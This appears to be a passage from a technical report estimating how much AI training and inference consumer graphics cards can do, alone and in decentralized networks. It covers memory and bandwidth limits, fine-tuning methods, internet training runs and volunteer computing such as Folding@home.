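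Another approach is to compress the stored numbers. In *Q-GaLore*, Zhang, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) compressed weights and gradients enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on a 16 GB RTX 4060 Ti. Training can therefore take less memory than the 16-byte rule suggests.

The arithmetic limit is not soft. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a common rule of thumb is to use at least 20 tokens per parameter:

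6 × 7 billion × 140 billion = 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

At 40% of peak speed with 32-bit accumulation, an RTX 4060 Ti would need more than ten years for this, and an RTX 5090 about two years and three months. The RTX 5090 would take about two months to train a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest it can fit without memory-saving techniques. One person with one card can train a small language model, but not one that competes with current models.

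### Fine-tuning on one card

Memory-saving techniques have made the most difference in fine-tuning. Someone adapting a finished model does not have to change all its weights and can store the unchanged ones in a very compact form. The usual method combines low-rank adapters with quantized weights.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small addition to a large grid of weights. Suppose that the grid has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. The software freezes it and adds two thin grids, A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns and B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns. For an input x, the layer now calculates:

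output = W·x + B·(A·x).

A and B together have 131,072 weights, 0.8% as many as W. B starts out filled with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only A and B, so only they need gradients, precise copies and running averages. The number 16 is the rank, and a higher rank lets the adapter learn more but takes more memory.

Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits. In a common 4-bit scheme, the software splits the frozen weights into blocks of 64 and divides each block by its largest absolute value, called the scale. It then rounds each result to the nearest of 16 fixed levels and stores the level's 4-bit number, along with one scale per block. To compute a layer, the card converts the stored numbers back into approximate 16-bit weights, uses them in the multiplication, and discards them. The rounding makes the frozen weights slightly wrong,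 but the adapter is trained with these errors present and can partly correct for them.

The table breaks down the memory that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, needs to process texts of 2,048 tokens one at a time.

| Item | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|
| 7 billion frozen weights at about 4.1 bits | 3.6 |
| 1 billion weights for reading and choosing tokens, kept at 16 bits | 2.1 |
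| Adapters of rank 16 on every layer, 42 million weights at 16 bytes | 0.7 |
| Stored activations, with recomputation | 0.5 |
| Scores for every possible next token, and their gradients | 2.1 |
| Working space and software | about 1.0 |
| Total | about 10 |

Full training of the same model would need 128 GB before activations. A 12 GB card can handle the 10 GB version, and software that calculates the next-token scores in pieces can fit it onto an 8 GB card. The documentation of Unsloth, a popular fine-tuning program, lists minimum memory of about 6 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, 26 GB for 32 billion and 41 GB for 70 billion. At these minimums, which assume short texts, an RTX 5090 can fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter model and a workstation card can fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model.

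Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model also takes little time. An RTX 4090 would need about two hours for 10 million tokens, roughly a hundred books.

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) introduced this combination in *QLoRA* and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB card. After 24 hours of training, the model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a test of chat answers judged by GPT-4. That score does not establish near-equality with ChatGPT, because the test had only 80 questions and rewarded style. But the result did show that fine-tuning on one workstation card could noticeably change a large model's behavior.

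*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. They fall behind when the dataset contains more information than the adapter can store. A home user can therefore give a model a new style, format or specialty at fairly low cost, but teaching it a large new body of knowledge still takes bigger machines.

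### Running a model for one user

To run a model, a card needs room for the weights and for a cache. The size of the weights is a simple multiplication:

| Parameters | 16 bits (GB) | 8 bits (GB) | 4 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 14 billion | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| 70 billion | 140 | 70 | 35 |

Real 4-bit files are around a fifth larger than 4 bits per parameter would imply, because they include scaling factors and keep some sensitive layers at higher precision. A typical 4-bit file of Llama 3.1 8B takes 4.9 GB. Going from 16 to 8 bits usually causes almost no loss of quality, and going to 4 bits causes a small loss. Below 4 bits, the loss grows quickly.

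The cache holds two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token that the model has read or written so far. It saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for each new token. Its size is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so at 16 bits its key-value cache takes about 131,000 bytes per token. The cache takes about 1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 17 GB at the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens, which is over three times as much as the 4-bit weights.

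A model that fits on a card with a short context may not fit with a long one. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B takes nearly 20 GB in 4-bit form, and its cache takes twice as much memory per token as Llama's. That leaves room for perhaps 12,000 tokens on a 24 GB card and around 40,000 on an RTX 5090. Agents that work through large collections of files can quickly fill that space.

Speed depends mainly on bandwidth. To produce one token, an ordinary ("dense") model uses every weight once, so the card has to read all of them from memory. Then it starts again for the next token. The highest possible speed for one user is therefore:

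tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

For the 4.9 GB model on an RTX 5090, this gives 1,792 ÷ 4.9 = 366 tokens per second. Reading the weights takes 2.7 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic would take about 0.04 milliseconds at the card's FP16 peak, so the Tensor cores are idle almost 99% of the time. Most of the card's FLOP/s in a hardware count therefore go unused in this job.

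Measured speeds come reasonably close to the ceiling when the model is large for the card. Dai's *GPU Benchmarks on LLM Inference* (2024) tested many cards with llama.cpp, the most widely used program for running models at home, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

| Card | 16-bit: ceiling | 16-bit: measured | 4-bit: ceiling | 4-bit: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | does not fit | does not fit | 91 | 71 |
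| RTX 3090 | 58 | 47 | 190 | 112 |
| RTX 4090 | 63 | 54 | 205 | 128 |
| H100 (plug-in version) | 125 | 68 | 407 | 144 |

All figures are in tokens per second. The H100 tested has 2,000 GB per second of bandwidth, not the standard 3,350. It was only 13% faster than the RTX 4090 at 4 bits, although the RTX 4090 counts as a third of a standard H100. With one user and a small model, fixed delays between steps take up much of the time, and a faster chip barely shortens them. The tests are from 2024, and newer software has probably raised some of these speeds.

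A model slightly too large for a card's memory runs much more slowly than its size alone would suggest. An RTX 5090 could generate up to 43 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model in a 42 GB file if the whole model fit on the card. With 28 GB on the card and 14 GB in main memory, which the processor reads at 90 GB per second, the maximum falls to about 6 tokens per second, because reading the third of the model in main memory takes 91% of the time.

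### Mixture-of-experts models

Many newer open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's weights for each token. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network selects a few of them for each token. The card still has to store every expert, because the next token may need different ones, but it reads only the selected ones. The memory needed therefore depends on the model's total number of parameters, while speed depends on the number used per token.

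OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, has about 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token. Its file is about 13 GB, so it fits on a 16 GB card. It reads only about 3.7 GB per token, which puts its ceiling on an RTX 5090 near 480 tokens per second. A dense model with the same file size would read all 13 GB for each token, limiting it to 138 tokens per second. NVIDIA reported up to 256 tokens per second for gpt-oss-20b on the RTX 5090 when OpenAI released the model.

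These models also make main memory more useful. The larger gpt-oss-120b takes about 65 GB, twice the capacity of an RTX 5090 and more than any gaming card can hold. A PC can keep the experts in main memory and everything else on the card. It then reads only around 2 GB of experts from main memory for each token, which would allow about 45 tokens per second, faster than most people read. But few gaming PCs have 64 GB or more of main memory.

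DeepSeek's R1, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up over 330 GB, more than almost any gaming PC has in card and main memory combined.

### Why serving many users favors data-center chips

A company that serves a model to the public can process many users' requests at once. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's current token, so it does more computation per read and uses more of the Tensor cores' speed. But each user needs a separate cache, so the memory left after loading the weights limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

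One example is Qwen3-32B at 4 bits, with 8,000 tokens of context per user and 2 GB reserved for software. The total speed has the same kind of limit as before, except that the chip now reads the weights and every user's cache for each round of tokens.

| Chip | Users who fit | GB read per round | Ceiling, one user (tokens per second) | Ceiling, all users together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 4 | 28 | 82 | 250 |
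| H100 | 27 | 78 | 154 | 1,160 |

An RTX 5090 is worth about half an H100 when serving one user, a bit more than the 0.42 that its arithmetic speed suggests, but about a fifth of an H100 when running a busy service. The difference between these two values comes almost entirely from the H100's extra 48 GB of memory, and it grows with longer contexts or larger models.

Mixture-of-experts models strengthen the data centers' advantage. When a chip serves many users, their tokens go to different experts, so the chip reads most of the model in every round. Operators get the best results by spreading the experts over many linked chips and serving hundreds of users from the whole group.

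No single factor converts the consumer stock's 23 million H100e into inference capacity. The effective capacity is higher than that figure if each owner runs a small model privately, and much lower if someone tries to use the cards for a commercial service.

### How far models on a consumer card trail the frontier

Large models don't fit in a consumer card's memory, so the usefulness of home hardware depends on how good small models are. Epoch AI found that open-weight models that fit on a single RTX 5090 matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It used four measures: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU-Pro, a broader question set; a combined index from the company Artificial Analysis; and user ratings on the website LMArena.

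Some pairs from Epoch AI's data show what the lag looks like on two of those measures:

| Open model | Parameters | GPQA-Diamond | Index | Frontier model with similar scores | GPQA-Diamond | Index | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 (December 2024) | 15 billion | 57.5 | 28 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 54 | 29 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528, Qwen3 8B (May 2025) | 8 billion | 61 | 42 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 60 | 43 | 8 |
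| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 32 billion | 74 | 51 | o1 (December 2024) | 75 | 52 | 7 |

These comparisons probably overstate how well the small models perform. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, compared with private benchmarks, public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of models for consumer cards, the lag would be one to two years. That correction may be too large, because the companies that host open models for private tests sometimes run them with subtle faults.

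Epoch AI's data on consumer-sized models end in August 2025, and its later review of the year's work still gives their lag as "only a year or less". Its newer evidence covers open-weight models of any size. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index, so a general slowdown in open models is unlikely to have widened the consumer lag. But many of the leading open models are far too large for a gaming card, so the four-month average doesn't measure the current lag for models that fit on one.

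The 8-billion-parameter model in the table matters most for the size of the ungoverned stock, because about 240 million consumer and workstation GPUs have enough memory to run it at 4 bits, while about 7 million have the 24 GB or more that a 32-billion-parameter model needs. But the smaller model is a reasoning model, which generates long chains of intermediate steps before the final answer. An RTX 4060 runs it at no more than about 55 tokens per second, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take at least three minutes. The card's 8 GB of memory also has room for only one or two such chains at a time.

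## Interconnect: what happens when many consumer cards work on one model

Several cards can together hold a model that is too large for one. Four RTX 4090s have 96 GB of memory in total, more than an H100. But cards that share a model must constantly exchange data, and the links between consumer cards are much slower than those between data-center chips. Cards in the same room can still train a model together fairly well. Cards in different homes would spend nearly all their time waiting for data, unless their owners used training methods that exchange far less of it.

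### How chips divide the work

During training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate a gradient for every weight and adjust the weights, a cycle that can repeat hundreds of thousands of times. Each round builds on the previous one, so the chips have to share their results before they go on. What they send depends on how the software splits the job.

In data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients, so that all the copies make the same adjustment. They usually do this with a ring all-reduce. N machines form a ring and cut their gradients into N pieces. Each machine passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After N − 1 passes every machine has the finished total for one piece, and another N − 1 passes carry all the totals to everyone. Each machine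 therefore sends:

2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the gradients.

With many machines, that is almost twice the size of the gradients, once per update.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model into groups of consecutive layers, called stages, and puts each stage on a different machine. A machine sends its activations to the next stage and later receives gradients for them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8.6 billion parameters in which a text of 4,096 tokens produces 4,096 × 5,120 numbers at each stage boundary. At 32 bits each, that is 84 megabytes (MB). This is much less than the gradients for all the model's parameters, but that much data crosses the boundary in each direction for every text.

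Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer across several cards, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. The common version does this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, therefore needs 320 exchanges to train on one text. If the text has 4,096 tokens and eight cards share the work in 16-bit numbers, each card sends about 38 GB in total.

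Large companies combine these methods and use the fastest links for the heaviest traffic. Tensor parallelism normally stays inside one machine, while pipeline and data parallelism run between machines. According to Avraham and colleagues, Meta used all three, plus a method for splitting long texts, to train Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s.

### What the links can carry

The table shows how long a card would need to send 40 GB, which is the traffic for averaging 20 GB of gradients. A 10-billion-parameter model produces 20 GB of gradients at 16 bits per gradient. The speeds are for one direction, so they are half of what NVIDIA lists, which is 900 GB per second for the H100's NVLink connection and 128 GB per second for the RTX 5090's PCI Express (PCIe) slot.

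| Link | GB per second | Time for 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 | 450 | 0.09 seconds |
| PCIe 5.0 slot, RTX 5090 | 64 | 0.6 seconds |
| Data-center network port, 400 Gbit/s | 50 | 0.8 seconds |
| Older PCIe 4.0 slot, in practice | about 25 | 1.6 seconds |
| Business internet, 10 Gbit/s | 1.25 | 32 seconds |
| Home internet, 200 Mbit/s | 0.025 | 27 minutes |
| Home internet, 100 Mbit/s | 0.0125 | 53 minutes |
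| Home internet, 60 Mbit/s | 0.0075 | 89 minutes |

The last row is the most realistic for a home, because Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speeds at around 60 Mbit/s.

How much these times matter depends on how long the card spends calculating. A 10-billion-parameter model needs more memory for training than any gaming card has, but if it fit, an RTX 5090 running at 40% of its training peak would take about 6 seconds to process 8,000 tokens. The exchange would then take up about a fifth of the card's time over a 25 GB per second link, and more than 99.8% over a 100 Mbit/s link.

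Processing more text between exchanges helps only up to a point called the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch barely improves each update. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens for its 671-billion-parameter V3 model. Even with batches that large, ordinary data parallelism over 60 Mbit/s connections would take about 5,000 years to train DeepSeek-V3, because each of the 235,000 updates would need eight days of communication.

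Distance between cards can cancel the benefit of adding more of them. In the small-scale experiment reported in *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* (2026), two RTX cards in one machine trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, faster than four cards divided between two distant sites. Speed also depended on how the work was divided. With four cards and the larger model, combining pipeline stages with splitting individual layers across cards reached 2.32 trillion operations per second, compared with 0.44 trillion for plain data parallelism, though both are a tiny fraction of what one such card can do.

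Consumer cards can do serious training when slow links don't limit them. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) reports training models of about 2 billion parameters from scratch on RTX 5090s, using up to 1.4 trillion tokens. The best of them cost less than $6,900 in computing and came close to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. At six operations per parameter per token, the longest run took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. A rack of gaming cards at a small company is therefore more practical for training than the same number of cards spread among strangers with one each.

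### How to send less

The best-known way to reduce the traffic is to exchange data less often. In the DiLoCo method, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each machine starts from the same weights and makes many updates independently. The machines then average the changes in their weights, use the result to update the shared weights, and begin again. Performance fell only slightly with up to 500 local updates between exchanges.

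In the example of the 10-billion-parameter model, running 500 local updates before each 53-minute exchange would reduce the exchange time to about 6.4 seconds per update. The RTX 5090 would then spend almost half of its time calculating, instead of 0.2%.

Compression reduces the size of each exchange. The method called SparseLoCo, from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), combines it with local updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Their software divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of those takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so:

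(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) = 146.

The update is therefore 146 times smaller than it would be with full 32-bit numbers. The software saves most of what it didn't send and adds it to the next update, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

Data parallelism is also hard for owners of gaming cards because every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training the 72-billion-parameter model takes over 1,100 GB. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-center chips.

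Pipeline parallelism avoids this, because each machine holds only its own stage. But the 84 MB that cross a boundary for each text would take 3.4 seconds on a 200 Mbit/s connection, which is still too slow. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research, which develops training over the internet, reduce the traffic by building the model so that each layer's output always lies in a small part of the space of possible outputs. The sender can then describe a token with a short list of coordinates instead of 5,120 numbers, and the receiver can reconstruct the full list exactly. This cuts the traffic about a hundredfold and the transfer time to a few hundredths of a second per text.

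Several machines hold copies of each stage, and these copies have to stay similar. The machines average a small fraction of their weights at a time while they continue to train.

### What it costs in quality, delay and reliability

All these methods give slightly worse results than ordinary training, and the gap grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one DiLoCo machine to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a single data center to get the same result. Nobody has tested this at that scale, so the factor of six is a guess, but the growing gap is a good reason not to treat thousands of home cards as one computer with their combined speed.

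Finished models suggest that the loss can be modest in smaller groups. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in an ordinary data center on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. But Llama 2 did better on some other tests, and it dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind current ones. A large training run over the internet also doesn't guarantee a good model. Approved contributors trained Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience this way, and after using more than half as much compute as Covenant-72B, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%.

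Communication caused little delay for Covenant-72B. Participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, so their chips were working 94.5% of the time. Each participant uploads a compressed update of about 2 GB and downloads everyone else's. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads, similar to a good home connection. At those speeds, one upload and 19 downloads would take about 12 minutes. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, so an actual home connection would probably take much longer. The downloads also grow with the number of participants, so this method suits a group of 20 better than a group of thousands.

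Home computers also go offline without warning. Ordinary training software stops when one machine fails, and even Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Companies restart from a saved copy, but that would be impractical in a network where someone leaves every few minutes. The Covenant-72B run kept spare machines active to replace any that left, with an average of 24.4 machines active and 16.9 whose updates counted. Because anyone could join and some might send useless updates, its software also tested whether each participant's update improved the model.

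During its 40-day run, the Pluralis network handled 669 arrivals and 607 departures. In tests on a smaller model, it worked with machines whose speeds differed by up to a factor of ten, but training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

Slow connections were harder to accommodate. In simulations, exchanges failed more often at 50 and 100 Mbit/s, so Avraham and colleagues required 200 Mbit/s and a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The required speed is more than three times the typical home upload speed, so most owners of suitable cards probably couldn't have joined.

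### The largest published runs

The table lists the main training runs carried out over the internet that have public figures, and adds xAI's Grok 4 for comparison. The compute totals for the internet runs are based on six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0 (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
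| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, plus the company's own |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Mix of home and rented GPUs |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Updates from up to 20 participants counted per round, at least 70 over the run; at least 8 B200s expected of each |
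| Grok 4 (2025) | not public | not public | 5 × 10²⁶ | xAI's own data center |

Consumer cards took part in the runs in the first three rows. Pluralis gives the number of GPUs for Node0, its first public run, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* gives the sizes of all three runs. The company describes the 13-billion-parameter run as a systems test, which explains why it is smaller than the one before it.

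Pluralis-8B is the best evidence so far of what home cards can do together. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second and did 63% as much training per unit of peak speed as a group of H100s in one place. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed close to that of a comparable data center run.

The pool was small, however. The published efficiency of 4.2 tokens per trillion operations implies a total peak of about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 16 bits, equal to 41 H100s. Much of that didn't come from volunteers, so "trained on consumer GPUs" overstates the role of consumer cards. Early in the run, a dashboard from Pluralis showed that the company's own machines supplied 92% of the computing speed and contributors 8%. If the company's machines kept supplying the same speed while the total grew, contributors supplied about a third by the time the network reached its full speed.

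Covenant-72B used 18 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B and ran on data-center GPUs. Its batch sizes and round times imply that the run lasted about 80 days. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 also ran on data-center GPUs. These two runs show that training can work over the internet, but they provide little evidence about training on gaming PCs.

Grok 4, the largest known training run in 2025, took about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B and about 20,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so the largest runs of late 2026 may be closer to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would make both ratios ten times as large.

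### Could home computers train a frontier model?

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered massively decentralized training infeasible with the methods of the time. A year later, Aarne and Petrie doubted that home computers would ever train frontier models. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the news outlet Transformer that training one on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. He said that every cable and connection adds a delay, and that even light in a fiber takes a noticeable time to travel long distances (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*).

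In *Decentralized Training Looms*, written for Pluralis, Long (2024) argued the opposite, saying that there is "no core technical blocker" and that low bandwidth had become an ordinary research problem. Researchers had already trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters over 200 Mbit/s links at about half the normal speed. Long also expected decentralized networks to assemble far more computing power than any company, as cryptocurrency mining had done.

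The runs since then support Long on bandwidth. Pluralis-8B was more than six times the size of his example and lost less efficiency. Larger models should even ease the problem. If a model becomes twice as wide, the traffic between stages doubles, but the arithmetic within each layer roughly quadruples, so the cards have more time to send each byte. This benefit is limited because a gaming card's memory can hold only a few layers of a very large model, so the network needs more stages and every text has to make more trips across the internet. Avraham and colleagues found that once participants met the entry requirement, delays and GPU speed limited their run rather than bandwidth.

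Long's argument about size looks much weaker. He relied partly on Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, but their machines can only mine. Ethereum is a better precedent, since its miners ran some 20 million GPUs in 2022. Those GPUs could work together easily because each guess was independent of the others. Data centers have also grown a lot since 2024. For training, all the world's consumer and workstation cards now equal about 11.5 million H100s, compared with 43 million for data-center accelerators. A volunteer network can no longer be several orders of magnitude larger than the centralized stock, because there aren't enough gaming cards.

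The number of cards that a frontier run would take is also daunting. Doing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days requires 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If the cards achieved a fifth of their peak speed, roughly as in the Pluralis-8B run, that would take:

- about 1.8 million RTX 4090s, or
- about 9 million average consumer GPUs.

The cards would have to run day and night on fast connections, and this doesn't count the extra compute that large numbers of participants seem to require. The largest of the consumer runs had fewer than 2,000 GPUs.

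In a December 2025 review of over 100 papers, Epoch AI concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that the developers working on it are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. It found that the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

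The largest published runs have grown more slowly than that since 2024. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and their reports came out about 15 months apart, so growth was roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they are no evidence that the gap is closing. The starting point may also be lower than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI estimated the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, but the run's token counts and round times imply about 7 × 10¹⁶.

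To estimate how far volunteer networks could grow, Epoch AI looks at Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that this speed doesn't carry over directly to AI because the work is very different. But starting from the number of GPUs instead gives a fairly similar estimate. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs, and the same number of today's average consumer GPUs, running at a fifth of their peak training speed, would do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is 600 times the compute used to train Pluralis-8B and 3% of that used to train Grok 4.

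A network of that size would be remarkable, and past volunteering gives no reason to expect a larger one. Payment might attract more people, as it did in mining. Epoch AI's upper estimate, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assumes that as much money is invested in the network as in Bitcoin. But developers with $30 billion would have little reason to spend it on scattered gaming cards when they could build a data center. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can adopt any method that improves decentralized training, so better methods don't necessarily narrow the gap.

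Sastry and colleagues' judgment is therefore out of date for models with around 10 billion parameters but still right for frontier models. Aarne and Petrie's doubt is well founded for the foreseeable future, mainly because so many cards and people would be needed. Doubting that it will ever happen is harder to defend, since no known technical limit rules it out.

The more immediate concern for regulators is a model that is well behind the frontier but still capable of harm. Epoch AI notes that when enforcement relies on finding large data centers, decentralized projects limit the size of models that rules can affect. So far these projects have been easy to find. Pluralis, for example, ran the server that decided who could join its network, assigned the machines to stages and published the results as they came in. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training network had yet become fully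 decentralized, though several developers aimed for this.

### Jobs that don't need fast links

Running a finished model is different because each card can work alone once its owner has downloaded a model that fits in its memory. If a request comes over the internet, the question and a 1,000-token answer come to a few kilobytes of text, which takes about a millisecond to upload at 60 Mbit/s. A million cards can answer a million separate questions at the same time, so their speeds add up for this kind of work.

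The advantage disappears when one model has to be spread over several homes. BigScience's *Petals* software lets volunteers each load some of a model's layers and pass the activations to the next volunteer. It produces at most 6 tokens per second for one user of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, because each token must pass through the whole chain before the next can start. That is enough for a slow chat, but a workstation card that holds the entire model at 4 bits is several times faster.

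Reinforcement learning lies somewhere between training and inference. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that generating the answers the model learns from often takes more than 90% of the time. Home machines can generate these answers separately and send back only text, while a data center updates the weights. The home machines need new weights from time to time, which for a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits means downloading 64 GB. That takes about 85 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, but the machines can keep working with weights that are a few updates old.

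Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with answers from more than 800 machines. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say the cause may have been a more general problem with reinforcement learning.

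## Utilization, power and availability: how much of the installed speed could be used

In theory, consumer and workstation cards can do as much training arithmetic as 11.5 million H100s. A volunteer network as popular as Folding@home was in 2020 would supply about 270 H100 equivalents (H100e) for training a frontier model. A network that paid its members as well as Ethereum mining once did might supply 26,000 H100e. Both figures are far below the total, mostly because only a small share of owners would take part.

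The estimate multiplies the installed speed by five fractions:

usable speed = installed speed × memory × participation × hours × utilization × work kept.

- **Memory** is the share of installed speed on cards with enough memory for the job.
- **Participation** is the share of that speed whose owners do the job or lend their cards for it.
- **Hours** is the share of the time that those cards are on and free, and connected if the job needs a connection.
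- **Utilization** is the fraction of peak speed that a card reaches while it runs the job.
- **Work kept** is the share of the finished computing that ends up in the result, after crashes, late results and repeats for checking.

The memory fraction follows from the earlier estimates. Cards with at least 8 GB account for 20 of the 23 million H100e, or 87%, and cards with at least 16 GB account for 7 million, or 30%. The 16 GB figure could be wrong by a factor of two.

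### Folding@home and the size of volunteer networks

Folding@home, the protein-simulation project, is the best test of how many people will lend a graphics card without payment. Its work suits home computers because each machine simulates a small piece independently and contacts the server only at the start and end. When the project began studying the COVID-19 virus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months.

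*SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) estimates Folding@home's peak speed at 1.01 exaFLOPS (1.01 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), counted as the operations an ordinary PC processor would need for the same work. Counted in the GPUs' own operations, the total is about half as large. The estimate multiplies the number of devices that took part within a three-day window, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores, by an assumed speed for each. The assumed speed per GPU is deliberately low, a third of what a good gaming card from 2014 could do.

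The project's website counted every device that had returned work in the past 50 days, so its totals are much higher. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reports about 436,000 GPUs and 1.5 exaFLOPS for March 25, 2020. By mid-April the figure had passed 2.4 exaFLOPS, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*. Epoch AI's estimate of how far volunteer AI training could grow starts from 2.4 exaFLOPS, so it probably assumes more than twice as many machines as were active at the same time.

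If sales before 2019 were similar to later ones, people owned 300 to 400 million discrete GPUs in early 2020. The 280,000 GPUs were just under 0.1% of that stock. Even 2.4 exaFLOPS corresponds to only about 670,000 GPUs, or 0.2%. Some of the contributing GPUs weren't in homes. Members of the project's forum traced one of the largest contributors to what looked like rented Amazon servers.

The project's speed began to fall within weeks. Posts in the forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!* record a drop to 1.99 exaFLOPS, almost 25% below the peak, and then to 1.71. Later posts by psaam0001, Kirito309 and others put it under 1.6 around the start of July, nearly 40% below the peak after less than three months. The 50-day window understates the loss, because people who quit stay in the count for seven weeks. By late October 2025 the speed was about 25 petaFLOPS, 1% of the April 2020 figure.

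Volunteers blamed summer heat, electricity bills and fading news coverage. A moderator added that some donors' machines sat idle because the servers couldn't hand out work fast enough. A network of this size needs a lot of central infrastructure, even for work as easy to divide as protein simulation.

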